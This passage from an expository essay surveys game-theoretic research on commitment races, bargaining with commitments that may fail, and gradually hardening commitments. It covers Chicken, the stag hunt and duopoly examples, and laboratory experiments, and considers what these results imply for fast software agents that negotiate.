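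The same reasoning applies to Chicken if the cost of committing starts above 3 and falls smoothly while the drivers can act in ever shorter rounds. One driver commits when the cost is just under 3, which reduces the leader's net payoff from 4 to about 1, and crashes almost disappear. The drivers are no better off than before, because they now lose the leader's advantage to the cost of committing early instead of to crashes. A commitment device that suddenly becomes free to both drivers is much more dangerous, because the leader's whole advantage is available in the first round.

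Thijssen finds that firms do not race for the lead when conditions change too quickly for them to replay the contest and a tie leaves both worse off than following. Either one firm leads at the date it would have chosen if no other firm could lead, or there is no equilibrium.

### Two effects of a shorter reaction lag

Suppose that both drivers intend to commit at some point during a window of length W unless they first see that the other has done so, and that each picks its moment at random. They crash if the two moments fall within the reaction lag d of each other, because neither then sees the other in time. The probability is

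2d/W − (d/W)².

With a window of ten seconds, that is 19% if the lag is one second and 0.2% if it is ten milliseconds. Faster reactions help here. When L = 0, the shorter lag raises the average payoff from 2.03 to almost 2.5, the midpoint between the leader's 4 and the follower's 1.

The crash rate falls when the lag d shrinks relative to the window W. If software also shortens the window by the same factor, because the whole negotiation now takes a tenth of a second instead of ten seconds, d/W and the crash rate don't change.

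The larger problem is that a driver who can choose when to commit will not do so at random. If the lag is one second and the other driver is equally likely to commit at any point in the ten seconds, committing at the start succeeds 90% of the time. It earns 3.6 on average at L = 0 and 2.8 at L = 8, compared with 2.03 and 0.5 for committing at a random moment. So both drivers move towards the start. They can't both be certain to commit there, because each would then prefer to wait, so they end up in the randising race over rounds, with each round about as long as the lag.

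| Reaction lag, with a ten-second window | Crashes, random moments | Crashes, chosen moments, L = 0 | Crashes, chosen moments, L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 19% | 60% | 12% |
| 10 milliseconds | 0.2% | 60% | 14% |

When there are very many rounds and L = 0, at least one driver commits in the first round 94% of the time. At L = 8, the chance that at least one has committed reaches 94% after about five rounds. If the lag is ten milliseconds, those rounds still take only about 50 milliseconds, and the rest of the window goes unused.

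When time comes in steps, a driver can't reliably avoid a crash by acting just after the moment when the other is likely to commit. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) explains that no moment just after the other player's move still belongs to the same step, so players who act with positive probability in a step risk acting together, even when that is the worst outcome for both.

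Assuming that time is continuous and reactions are instant does not help either. A strategy such as "commit at the first instant after the other has failed to" then has no meaning, because no instant comes directly after another. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, proves that games described by players' actions over time are well defined only if the set of moments is essentially well ordered, which means roughly that there is always a next moment. Ordinary continuous time does not have this property.

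In *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty* (2017), Calford and Oprea had laboratory subjects play a simple timing game in separate steps, in continuous time, or in continuous time with a delay before anyone could respond. Standard theory predicts that even a very short delay should make people behave as they do when time comes in steps. Delays did have this effect in some settings, but it weakened as they got shorter, and behaviour approached the continuous-time pattern as the delay shrank towards zero. Calford and Oprea attribute this to changes in the players' uncertainty about each other's strategies, which the equilibrium calculation leaves out. Software agents might not share that uncertainty, particularly if they run the same code, so they may not show the same gradual pattern.

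### Taking turns

The drivers in these races can crash because they choose simultaneously. If they strictly alternate and each sees the other's last move before acting, they don't crash. The driver with the first turn commits at once and gets 4, the best payoff in the game, while the other yields. If the first driver waited, the other would commit on the next turn and the first would get only 1. This holds for any number of turns from two up, however bad the crash would be.

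A prescribed order can also help in other games. In *Sequential Commitment Games* (2015), Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz study a mediator who knows nothing about the players' payoffs and can only fix the order in which they make voluntary, unconditional commitments. They find a type of order that leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome, one that cannot be improved for one player without harming another, in every two-player game. This cannot be guaranteed with four or more players. A Pareto-efficient outcome can still be unequal. In Chicken, the outcome in which the first driver gets 4 and the second gets 1 is Pareto-efficient, even though each would get 3 if both yielded.

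Turn-taking can also arise without a mediator. Steg notes that when firms act at fixed dates, there are further equilibria in which each firm adopts only in its own periods. Who adopts first then depends on who has the first period and on exactly how the calendar is set. This doesn't help two strangers much, because they would dispute whose turn comes first instead of racing to commit.

Chance can settle that dispute if opportunities to commit reach the two drivers at random, separate moments, for instance because of network delays neither controls. Whoever gets the first opportunity takes it, and a crash occurs only if the other's opportunity arrives within the reaction lag. If one agent receives opportunities ten times as often as the other, it will be first in ten cases out of eleven, so being faster than the other side gives a clear advantage. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2013) similarly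 find that when players can revise their planned actions at random moments before a deadline, which equilibrium prevails depends on the payoffs and on how often each player can revise compared with the other.

### When both sides want the same outcome

In Chicken, the two drivers disagree about who should lead. Free early commitment does not always help even in a game of common interest, where both players would be happy for either of them to lead.

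Van Damme and Hurkens use a game in which two players each choose one of two actions. Each player gets 2 if both choose the first action and 1 if both choose the second. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Either player could secure 2 by committing to the first action while the other waited. But it is also an equilibrium for both to commit at once to the second, because a player who expects the other to do this would get nothing by committing to the first. Van Damme and Hurkens rule this equilibrium out only by using stricter definitions of equilibrium, including some modelled on evolution.

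Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, get rid of the bad equilibrium with two small changes to the rules. In each period a player can do one of the following:

- irreversibly give up some of its actions, at a small cost;
- renounce any further commitments, at no cost;
- do nothing for now.

Once a period passes in which no player who can still commit gives up an action, the players choose from their remaining actions. Dutta and Ishii let players randomise over this final choice but not over their commitments.

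One example is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together. Each gets 100 if both go for the stag and 80 if both settle for hare. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 20, while the other gets 90. Both hunting hare is a safe equilibrium of the ordinary game. The example then lets the hunters give up an action at a cost of 1.

If neither hunter commits and both expect to hunt hare, either can give up hare, which lowers that hunter's payoff by 1. The other then does best by joining the stag hunt, so the first hunter earns 99 instead of 80. If both commit to hare at the same time, each earns 79, and either could have earned 80 by not committing, since the other would hunt hare anyway. That leaves only the stag hunt, which the hunters reach without committing, because each knows that the other could have forced it.

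Games with more actions can fail in a subtler way when players cannot renounce. In another example, two players earn payoffs only by matching on one of four actions. The payoffs are 5 and 7 at a, 4 and 3 at b, 2 and 2 at c, and 10 and 13 at d. Without renouncing, both players might pay to restrict themselves to b and c, and settle on b. A player who refused would face the same demand in the next period, under the threat of ending up at c. So both comply in the first period and get much less than they would at d.

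The option to renounce prevents this, because a player who renounces can no longer give in to the demand later. The other player, who has kept only b and c, then does best by ensuring they match on b. The player who renounced therefore gets b without meeting the demand, so neither would have met it in the first place. Dutta and Ishii prove that the best outcome is the only one left in pure coordination games, where the players rank every outcome in the same order, and in a class of games that includes the stag hunt.

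The results here depend heavily on the restriction on randomising. Dutta and Ishii show that if players may randomise over commitments, a game with payoffs of 2 for matching on the good action and 1 for matching on the bad one has an equilibrium in which, at a cost of 0.01, each player commits to the bad action about 98% of the time. The same restriction would remove the race from Chicken. With small costs and no randomising, at most one player in a game with two actions each gives up an action on the way to the outcome. One driver therefore leads, the other yields and nobody crashes, though the rules still don't determine which driver leads.

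Commitment can also leave both players worse off in their model. One game has a single ordinary equilibrium, in which each player gets 8. But both players may instead give up the action that leads there and get 6 each, minus the cost of committing. A player who kept that action would get 4 because of how the other would respond.

In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos ran laboratory experiments on the minimum-effort game, a common-interest game in which a group's result depends on whoever tries least and groups persistently fail to coordinate. Players earned significantly more when they could talk and commit to their words step by step than they did with several forms of non-binding talk.

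### Giving up some actions and keeping others

A driver who commits to standing firm has only one action left. A commitment can also rule out some actions and leave the rest open, as the output floor does in the duopoly, and both players may be able to make such commitments.

*Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) analyses games in which players first restrict themselves to some of their strategies and then play with what remains. *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii, 2022) illustrates the gain with a two-action game. Both players get 2 if both choose the first action, and both get 1 if both choose the second. If player 1 alone chooses the second action, it gets 3 and player 2 gets nothing. Because player 1 is tempted to do this, player 2 chooses the second action too, and each gets 1. If player 1 gives up the second action beforehand, while player 2 keeps both of its own, each gets 2. Renou shows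 that such restrictions can produce efficient outcomes even in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, repeated a fixed number of times.

*Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) identifies all the outcomes that two firms choosing quantities or prices can reach when they simultaneously restrict themselves, each to an unbroken range of actions. It proves that the firms can reach any of these outcomes by having one fix a single action while the other rules out everything above, or everything below, its best response to that action.

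The duopoly in which price is 1 minus total output shows what this allows. Suppose one firm fixes its output at 0.4 and the other commits to producing at least 0.3, its best response to 0.4. The first firm would like to move closer to the leader's output of 0.5, but the second firm will not cut its output below 0.3 in response. The price is 0.3, and the firms earn 0.12 and 0.09. Without the floor, the first firm would produce 0.5, and they would earn 0.125 and 0.0625. A follower that can't stop its competitor from leading can still limit how much it loses, and the floor doesn't reduce its profit, since it would produce 0.3 anyway.

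Bade and colleagues also show that the players generally cannot reach an efficient outcome in this way, although in some games both can do better than in any equilibrium of the original game. Allowing several rounds of successively narrower restrictions adds no new outcomes. This does not contradict the race in Chicken, where every extra round made things worse, because the proof covers players who choose from a continuous range and do not randomise, whereas the drivers in the race choose between discrete options and do randomise.

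When players have a limited list of actions, extra rounds can matter even if nobody randomises. In an example from Ishii, each player has five actions, and one round of restrictions can give each of them a payoff of at most 2. With four rounds, they can reach 9 and 10. Player 1 first gives up the action that player 2 fears most, player 2 responds by giving up two of its own, and each concession makes the next one safe.

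Dutta and Ishii give an example in which the order of such concessions matters. Each player gets 1 in the ordinary equilibrium and could get 3 if both gave up a tempting action. Player 1 must go first, because if player 2 went first, player 1 would commit to its own tempting action and earn 7. Fast agents could complete a sequence like this in milliseconds, but only if each waits to see the other's last concession before making its own.

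## Bargaining when commitments are cheap but may fail

The drivers in the race above always succeeded when they tried to commit, but real attempts sometimes fail. A union leader may discover that the members would have taken the lower wage, and a program may contain a bug. In bargaining, this chance of failure can lead both sides to attempt a commitment even when each knows the other is doing the same.

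In the models below, players divide a pie of size 1, and they get nothing if they never agree.

### Demands that may turn out to be stuck

Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) gave Schelling's idea its first formal model, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) restates it in a slightly simpler form. Two players simultaneously demand shares of a pie of size 1. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each player gets its demand plus half of what is left. If they add up to more, each player privately learns how much it would lose by breaking its commitment. With probability q the loss is more than the whole pie, and otherwise it is zero, so q measures how reliable the commitment is. Each player then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has offered. If only one sticks, it gets its full demand and the other gets what it was offered. If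 both accept, each gets the other's offer plus half the remainder, and if both stick, neither gets anything.

In one equilibrium, each player demands (1 + q)/2, the largest demand that a player will still give up if free to back down. Take q = 0.3, so that each demands 0.65. A free player who backs down gets 0.35 if the other is stuck and 0.5 if the other also backs down, an average of 0.455. Sticking to the demand would earn 0.65 in the 70% of cases where the other backs down and nothing otherwise, which also averages 0.455. Free players therefore back down, and bargaining fails only when both players are stuck, which happens with probability q², or 9%.

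Demanding half each would avoid that loss, but it is not stable when q = 0.3. Suppose one player demands 0.5 and the other raises its demand to 0.7. If the player demanding 0.7 is stuck, it gets 0.7 whenever its opponent can back down. If it is free, it accepts the other's offer, getting 0.5 from a stuck opponent and 0.6 from one who also accepts. Its average is 0.546, more than the 0.5 it would get by demanding half. Dutta proves that when q is below one half, every equilibrium of this model carries some risk of disagreement.

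At higher reliability, Crawford's model typically has efficient equilibria too, because a greedy player is more likely to meet an opponent who can't back down. But *A bargaining model in general equilibrium* (Gori and Villanacci, 2011) shows that disagreement can also be a high-probability equilibrium outcome. In the equilibrium where each player demands (1 + q)/2, if commitments hold 95% of the time, the players fail to reach a deal 90% of the time.

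### Paying to attempt a commitment

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008), each player either waits and stays flexible or pays a small cost c to try to commit to a demand of its choosing. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the other player's. If it fails, the player is flexible again but does not get c back.

A simplified version reproduces their results. Two flexible players split the pie equally. A flexible player who faces a committed player takes whatever the committed player did not demand. If both commitments hold and the demands add up to more than 1, both players get nothing.

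Ellingsen and Miettinen solve their game mainly by iterated strict dominance. A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy does better whatever the opponent does. The method deletes such strategies, then deletes any that are dominated in the smaller game, and repeats until no dominated strategies remain. This assumes less about the players than equilibrium does, because they don't have to predict each other's choices correctly.

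Commitments to half the pie or less go first. Waiting always earns at least as much and saves the fee. All the remaining demands exceed one half, so any two commitments that hold will clash. A commitment now pays only when the other player turns out to be flexible, and then a larger demand pays more. Demands between one half and the whole pie therefore go next. (If q = 1, an opponent who is certain to commit makes all these demands equally bad, but a strategy of usually demanding everything and occasionally waiting still beats each of them.) That leaves two strategies, with these payoffs for the row player:

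| | Other attempts | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempt** | (1 − q²)/2 − c | (1 + q)/2 − c |
| **Wait** | (1 − q)/2 | 1/2 |

If the other player waits, a player gains q/2 − c by attempting to commit rather than waiting. If the other player attempts, the gain is q(1 − q)/2 − c. When the other's commitment to the whole pie holds, a player gets nothing whether or not it has committed itself, so a clash adds no loss beyond the fee. Its own commitment raises its share only if it holds and the other's fails, which happens with probability q(1 − q), and it then gets the whole pie instead of half.

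So if c is below q(1 − q)/2, each player does best by attempting to commit, whatever the other does. At q = 0.9 this threshold is 0.045. Below it, both players attempt, and both commitments hold 81% of the time. Each player expects 0.095 − c, compared with 0.5 if both had waited. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both players attempt even if neither misjudges the other.

This agrees with Ellingsen and Miettinen's result for q below 1, where a single outcome survives and conflict occurs with probability q². Lowering the reliability q makes both players better off. At q = 0.5, conflict occurs a quarter of the time and each player expects 0.375 − c.

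### When commitments never fail

If q = 1, the second gain is zero, so a player who expects the other to commit does better by waiting and avoiding the fee. Miettinen and Perea, in a 2010 paper that extends the model, explain that it is better to stay flexible and sign when the other's commitment is certain to hold, but that even a small loophole gives a player reason to commit too, in the hope of being the only one whose commitment holds.

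The game is now a form of Chicken, and only the three outcomes that Ellingsen and Miettinen report survive. In two of them, one player commits and takes everything while the other waits. In the third, both randomise. If the other player attempts to commit with probability r, and the fee is c, attempting earns 1 − r − c and waiting earns (1 − r)/2, which are equal at r = 1 − 2c. Both players attempt, and the pie is lost, with probability (1 − 2c)², which is 96% if the fee is 1% of the pie. Each player's expected payoff is only c, so together they expect to keep just 2% of the pie in that case.

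An earlier paper, *Disagreement and authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), concludes that when commitments are irrevocable, negotiators cannot reach efficient compromises even if they can make any side-payments they like. It therefore argues that the only alternative to costly conflict is a relationship in which one side has authority over the other.

### Whether the cost or the failure rate vanishes first

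Software might make commitment both nearly free and nearly certain to hold. The prediction then depends on how the failure rate, 1 − q, compares with the fee, c. When the fee is small, attempting to commit is the dominant strategy if the failure rate is more than about twice the fee. At lower failure rates, the game becomes Chicken. The table shows the simplified model with c = 0.01, where the switch happens at a reliability, q, of about 98%.

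| Reliability q | What the players do | Chance of no deal | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Both attempt | 25% | 0.365 each |
| 0.90 | Both attempt | 81% | 0.085 each |
| 0.97 | Both attempt | 94% | 0.020 each |
| 0.99 | One attempts, one waits | 0% | 0.985 and 0.005 |
| 0.99 | Or both randomise | 96% | 0.010 each |
| 1.00 | One attempts, one waits | 0% | 0.990 and 0 |
| 1.00 | Or both randomise | 96% | 0.010 each |

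If the fee falls to zero but commitments can still fail, no outcome in which one player commits and the other waits is stable, because the player who should wait always has a reason to try committing too. If the failure rate falls to zero but a fee remains, one player can win by committing while the other waits, and the winner is whichever player both expect to commit. With no fee and no failures, a player facing a commitment to the whole pie gets nothing whether they commit or wait, so the slightest fee or doubt determines their choice.

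A fixed commitment fee is a smaller share of a larger pie, which makes large deals more dangerous than small ones. If a commitment costs one cent and fails once in ten thousand attempts, attempting it is dominant for any pie worth more than about €200. Below that, the fee is enough to deter a side that is sure the other will commit. If better engineering cuts the failure rate to one in a million, the threshold rises to about €20,000. Unless the fee grows with the deal, some deals will always be large enough for both sides to gamble on committing.

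### Seeing the attempt before responding

The gamble also depends on both players attempting to commit at the same time. A player would gain nothing by leaving its opponent a small share, since the opponent decides whether to attempt before seeing the offer. A player can gain by doing so if it goes first and the opponent sees its demand, even if the opponent can't see whether the commitment has held.

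As in Chicken, a single visible step is enough to remove the conflict. With the same payoffs and a negligible fee, the follower prefers to wait as long as the leader offers it at least (1 − q)/(2q) of the pie, which is 5.6% at q = 0.9. The leader then expects 0.90 and the follower 0.10, and a deal is certain. If the follower can also see that the commitment has held, the leader can offer nothing, because the follower would only waste a fee by committing too.

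### Does a commitment fail at random?

In an earlier draft, Dutta objects to how commitments fail in this model. It is easy to think of devices that force people to stick to a demand, but harder to see why a device would force them to give it up with a fixed probability, whatever the other side does. In Crawford's model, a player who can back down freely still chooses whether to do so, and will stick to its demand if it expects the other to back down.

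Dutta's own model lets the cost of breaking a commitment take any value in a range, and the players learn both costs almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. A large demand then becomes a disadvantage, because it leaves the opponent too little to make backing down worthwhile. Suppose one player demands 0.9 of the surplus and the other 0.6, backing down costs either of them 0.2, and both get 0 if neither backs down. The player demanding 0.6 would end up with −0.1 by accepting 0.1, so it holds to its demand. The player demanding 0.9 can accept 0.4 and keep 0.2, so it backs down.

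If both players face the same uncertain cost, each therefore wants to make the smaller of two clashing demands, and Dutta proves that disagreement can't occur in equilibrium. The same holds for separate costs if high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution over the same range. Both results assume that the players see the costs with a little noise, which determines who yields when either player could. If costs can only be zero or prohibitive, disagreement can still occur, even when both players face the same cost.

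For software commitments, the right model depends on the kind of failure. If a bug stops a rule from loading, the commitment fails regardless of the size of the demand, as Ellingsen and Miettinen assume. If the owner can override the rule by accepting a penalty, it fails when overriding is worth the penalty. This is closer to Dutta's model, where a larger demand is less likely to succeed. In another group of models, bargainers pretend they can't back down, which works only if the other side can't check.

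### Commitments that last one round

*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) studies commitments that never fail but expire after one round. Two players take turns making offers. Before each offer, both simultaneously commit to reject any deal that gives them less than some share, and then see each other's commitments. If they don't agree, they make new commitments in the next round. Committing has a small cost proportional to the share committed to, and a deal one round later is worth δ times as much, where δ < 1.

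Without commitments, the proposer has the advantage. If there is only one round and both sides get nothing without a deal, the proposer can keep the whole pie, since the responder can do no better than accept. Commitment shifts the advantage to the responder. The proposer has no reason to commit, because it sees the responder's commitment before making an offer and can match it. Knowing this, the responder commits to demanding all but the least the proposer would accept. In the one-round game the proposer would accept nothing, so the responder gets the whole pie.

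With many rounds, the proposer's alternative is to wait and become the responder. If the responder's share is R, waiting is worth δR, so the proposer must get that much now. The shares add up to 1, so R = 1/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9, the responder gets 0.526 and the proposer 0.474, the reverse of the split without commitments. The players agree at once with or without commitments.

No clash occurs because only one player has anything to gain from committing. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model the players are symmetric, whereas here everybody knows who will make the next offer. Miettinen and Perea stress that the commitments must also be short-lived. Inefficiency would return if the players expected them to bind in later rounds.

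Faster offers should shrink the responder's advantage, since a delay of a few milliseconds barely reduces the value of a deal. At δ = 0.999 the split is 50.03 to 49.97 in the responder's favor. But the proof assumes that the cost of committing, as a fraction of the committed share, is less than 1 − δ, which here is 0.1 percent. As rounds get shorter, the cost of committing must therefore fall too, or the result no longer applies.

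### More than two players

The voting rule matters when a group divides something. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) analyses groups of three or more. In each round, the members simultaneously attempt to commit to rejecting any deal that gives them less than some share. Each attempt succeeds with the same probability and lasts only for that round. A randomly drawn member then proposes a division, and the group votes. If the proposal fails, a new round begins, and what they are dividing is worth slightly less.

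If every member must agree, there is always an equilibrium in which all of them make demands so extreme that they can agree only if at most one commitment holds. Each member hopes theirs will be the one that does. Asking for less would rarely make a deal more likely, and it would reduce what the member gets from one. With three members whose commitments each hold with probability 0.9, the probability of a deal in a given round is 2.8%, compared with 19% for two players.

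Under unanimity there may also be an efficient equilibrium in which members make moderate, compatible demands. But a member can raise its demand to capture the share that becomes available when someone else's commitment fails. The efficient equilibrium therefore exists only when commitments are reliable enough to make this unprofitable, and the required reliability rises with group size.

If the voting rule lets a proposal pass with even one member left out, every equilibrium is efficient, however large the group. Suppose three members decide by majority, and the two who aren't proposing have committed to the same high share. The proposer needs only one of them, so each risks being left out. Either could remove that risk by asking for slightly less. They therefore undercut each other until nobody gains by committing to more than the value of waiting for another round.

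Delay does less harm when rounds are short. In the three-member example, if the pie loses a tenth of its value each round, the members together keep about 22% of it. If it loses one part in ten thousand each round, they keep 99.7%, although they still go through about 36 rounds on average. An earlier version, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, also concludes that unanimity does most damage when groups are large and their sessions far apart. Fast agents could therefore do a good deal of posturing under unanimity and lose little, provided that their commitments expire after each round.

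### What people did

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested the prediction that a responder who can commit takes nearly everything. They had 288 students in Jena play 16 rounds, dividing €12 with a new partner each time. One student proposed a split and the other had a minimum acceptable offer. If the offer was below that minimum, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing, so a responder could expect to get at most €10.

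The three treatments differed in who could commit beforehand to rejecting any share below a chosen amount. Commitments were free and always held. In the first treatment, nobody could commit, and self-interested players should leave the proposer with all €12. In the second, only the responder could commit, and should commit to €10. In the third, both could commit at the same time. Many outcomes are then possible in equilibrium, but a proposer who is at all unsure of the responder's commitment does better to wait and then offer the amount the responder committed to, so the responder should again get €10.

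No responder committed to €10. The average commitment was about €6.40, and most were close to an equal split. By the last round, responders were earning between €2.30 and €2.40 more than in the treatment without commitment, but this only brought them about level with the proposers. Students who proposed without facing commitments were much greedier than responders who could commit, even though the two positions offer almost identical incentives.

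In the third treatment, proposers also committed, although in theory they had no reason to. By the end, nearly all commitments on both sides were for €5 or €6, and almost every pair reached a deal. Compared with the treatment without commitment, agreement in the last round was 21 percentage points more likely when only responders could commit and 26 points more likely when both sides could. Letting both sides commit, which worries theorists most, produced no more conflict than letting only one side commit.

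Chlaß and Miettinen consider several explanations. A simple dislike of unequal outcomes doesn't explain why the proposers were greedier than the responders with mirrored incentives. A model in which people make random mistakes, but make costly ones less often, doesn't explain why proposers committed to equal splits. Two other motives fit the pattern better. One is returning kindness, where leaving somebody good options counts as kind. The other is a concern that both sides should have similar freedom to choose. Participants whose moral reasoning relied on equal rights tended to behave as this concern for equal freedom predicts.

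Software agents need not have either motive. An agent that cared only about money, and believed the same of its opponent, would commit to €10 in the second treatment and expect to get it. The third treatment is more encouraging, because once both sides expect a commitment to €6, committing to €6 is a best response even for a selfish player. Agents that shared that expectation could settle on the equal split for the same reason. But the students had 16 rounds of practice and an obvious equal split, and agents that have never dealt with each other and are dividing something harder to split evenly might lack both. The experiment also doesn't test Ellingsen and Miettinen's main prediction, because its commitments could not fail.

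Two other experiments that Chlaß and Miettinen discuss are closer to the situation of a person using an agent. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let one side in a similar game send a delegate whose incentives the other side could see, and both proposers and responders gained from sending one. Chen and colleagues (2024) let responders choose both a minimum offer and the cost of backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when that cost was high enough to make the minimum credible, yet responders often chose a lower cost. Responders also ignored whether the proposer had already committed, which can lead to clashes. A person who sets an agent's limits by hand might show the same restraint and carelessness, but an agent that sets its own limits to maximise its owner's payoff has no reason to show that restraint.

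## Cheap to make but costly to break: when speed stops mattering

Many everyday commitments become binding gradually. A company that books a hall for a conference can often cancel for free at first, but later has to pay part of the price, and in the final week all of it. In the races above, by contrast, an attempt to commit bound a player completely and at once. Caruana and Einav (2008), in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, study commitments that players can make freely but that carry a steadily growing penalty for breaking them. They find that once both players can revise their plans often enough, it no longer matters who moves first or who moves faster.

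### Announcements that harden

Two players each announce the action they intend to take on a fixed future date. They take turns, see each other's announcements, and may change their own as often as they like. The first announcement is free, but every later change carries a switching cost that rises continuously from zero and by the end exceeds anything a player could gain by changing. Only the final actions earn payoffs, and each player subtracts its total switching costs. Announcements therefore bind the players very little at first and completely by the end.

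The game has a last turn, so it can be solved backwards. A critical point is a turn at which a player would still abandon its current action, given what the other has announced, but would no longer do so at its next turn. Critical points divide the game into stages, and the players' strategies stay the same within each stage. In a game with two players and two actions each, Caruana and Einav prove that there are at most seven critical points, and so at most eight stages, even if the players have a million turns.

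### Chicken with a rising switching cost

In this version of the earlier game of Chicken, a crash gives player 1 zero and player 2 minus 1. The players still get 3 each if both yield. If only one yields, that player still gets 1 and the other gets 4. Switching at time t lowers a player's payoff by t, and each player has a turn every hundredth of a unit of time.

If both players have announced that they will stand firm, player 1 gains 1 by yielding and player 2 gains 2. The penalty for breaking the commitment exceeds player 1's gain after time 1 and player 2's gain after time 2. Between those times only player 2 would yield, and both players know it.

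The less obvious case is when player 1 has announced that it will yield and player 2 that it will stand firm. Shortly before time 2, player 1 could switch to standing firm at a cost of almost 2. Player 2 would then have to yield, also at a cost of almost 2, leaving player 1 with about 2 instead of 1 and player 2 with about −1. Player 2 does better by yielding before player 1 switches, because both then yield and player 2 keeps about 1 after its switching cost. So between times 1 and 2, player 2 chooses to yield whatever player 1 has announced.

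Player 1 can count on this before time 1. If it has announced that it will yield, it can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by switching, at a cost below 1. Player 2 can't prevent that, and delaying its own retreat only makes retreating more costly. So at the start, player 1 announces that it will stand firm and player 2 announces that it will yield. Neither switches, so neither incurs a switching cost, and they get 4 and 1. By contrast, when both players could commit irrevocably and had many chances to do so, each had an expected payoff of about 1 and they often crashed.

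Giving either player a hundred times as many turns changes none of this, but being very slow could matter. Suppose player 2 has a turn at time 0.9 and no other until time 2.1. If player 2 stands firm at 0.9, player 1 sees that player 2 can't respond in time and yields before time 1, so player 2 gets the 4. This can't happen under the theorem's assumption that turns are frequent enough for both players to act in every stage.

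Caruana and Einav's general result is that, for almost every set of payoffs, there is a turn length below which the stages, and the strategies within them, are the same for almost every timetable of turns. The result is also the same whether the players' costs rise over a month or a second, as long as they rise in the same proportion and both players get enough turns during the rise.

The outcome depends instead on how much each player would gain by backing down relative to its cost of doing so. If player 2's switching cost rose more than twice as fast as player 1's, player 2 would stop being willing to yield before time 1, and player 1 would have to yield. Caruana and Einav see the same kind of asymmetry in the contest between Boeing and Airbus over a very large airliner. Both companies put resources into one, and Boeing withdrew. Esty and Ghemawat had argued in 2002 that Boeing had more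 to gain by withdrawing, because a new airliner of that size would have competed most closely with its own 747.

### Keeping a competitor out

The main application is a market that opens on a known date, for instance when a patent expires. An incumbent can prepare to fight a newcomer, perhaps by building extra capacity. The incumbent's payoff comes first.

| | Newcomer enters | Newcomer stays out |
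|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent fights** | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| **Incumbent doesn't fight** | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

If the newcomer could commit first, it would enter and the incumbent would put up with it, for payoffs of 5 and 3. If the incumbent could commit first, it would commit to fighting and the newcomer would stay out, for payoffs of 10 and 0. With switching costs that rise as before, the newcomer instead stays out and the incumbent never fights, which gives the incumbent 12.

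Suppose the newcomer is preparing to enter and the incumbent isn't fighting. Until time 5, the incumbent would do better to start fighting, because driving the newcomer out is worth 10 minus the switching cost, while tolerating it is worth 5. The newcomer would leave if fought, because leaving would save it 10. Foreseeing this, the newcomer doesn't prepare to enter before time 5. After time 5, the incumbent would no longer gain by fighting, but entering would cost the newcomer more than the 3 it could earn.

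Caruana and Einav show that games of this kind have four possible outcomes. The table applies their conditions to the example and three variations of it.

| Change to the payoffs | What happens | Incumbent | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Newcomer stays out, incumbent never fights | 12 | 0 |
| Being fought costs the newcomer 2, not 10 | Newcomer enters, incumbent doesn't fight | 5 | 3 |
| Unopposed entry earns the newcomer 6, not 3 | Incumbent fights to the end, newcomer stays out | 10 | 0 |
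| Unopposed entry earns 4, and deterring entry by fighting earns the incumbent 7, not 10 | Incumbent fights until time 4, then stops | 8 | 0 |

In the second row, the newcomer saves only 2 by leaving a fight, while the incumbent saves 3 by ending it, so the incumbent gives way. In the third, entry is so attractive that if the incumbent stopped fighting, the newcomer would wait until restarting the fight was no longer worthwhile for the incumbent, and then enter. The incumbent therefore has to keep fighting. In the last row, entry stops being worthwhile at time 4. The incumbent fights until then and pays 4 to stop, which leaves it 8, more than the 7 it would earn by fighting to the end.

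A player may even adopt a position it intends to abandon. In another of their examples, player 1 has a good action that earns it 13 or 1, depending on player 2, and a bad action that earns it nothing. Player 2 would respond to the good action with the choice that leaves player 1 only 1, because that raises player 2's own payoff from 3 to 10. Player 1 therefore starts with the bad action, which makes player 2 prefer the other choice. Player 1 waits until time 7, when player 2 can no longer profit by changing, then pays 7 to switch to the good action and ends up with 6 instead of 1. The game has no uncertainty, so player 1 delays and pays the switching cost for purely strategic reasons.

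### How well this fits AI agents

The model requires a deadline that both players know and neither can move, such as an auction's closing time or the opening of a stock exchange. If two purchasing agents can keep haggling indefinitely, there is no last turn to reason back from, so the model's argument doesn't apply.

Gradual hardening is a more demanding condition. Caruana and Einav note that their theorem requires a switching cost that starts at zero and rises continuously to a prohibitive level. A software agent that adds an unchangeable rule to its own code goes from switching freely to being unable to switch in a single step. Suppose that in the Chicken example switching were free until time 1 and impossible afterwards. The player with the last turn before time 1 could only respond to the other's announcement, so the other player would win. Among agents that act every millisecond, the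 winner would depend on the exact timing of their clocks.

If each agent can choose when to make its own commitment irrevocable, Player 2, which loses under gradual hardening, has a reason to restart the race to commit. So the peaceful result requires that both sides lack an instant, irrevocable commitment device or be barred from using one. People who design markets for agents could arrange something like this. For example, a program could hold each side's deposit and make a little more of it forfeit every minute. What counts as gradual depends on the players' speed. A penalty that builds up over one second is gradual for an agent that acts every millisecond but sudden for a person.

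Players could also compete over how steeply their switching costs rise, since a player whose cost rises faster commits earlier. Caruana and Einav (2005), in a draft of the same paper, suggest treating the choice of switching cost as part of the player's action, with a further cost for changing it later. Their method then still applies, but only if this further cost also rises gradually.

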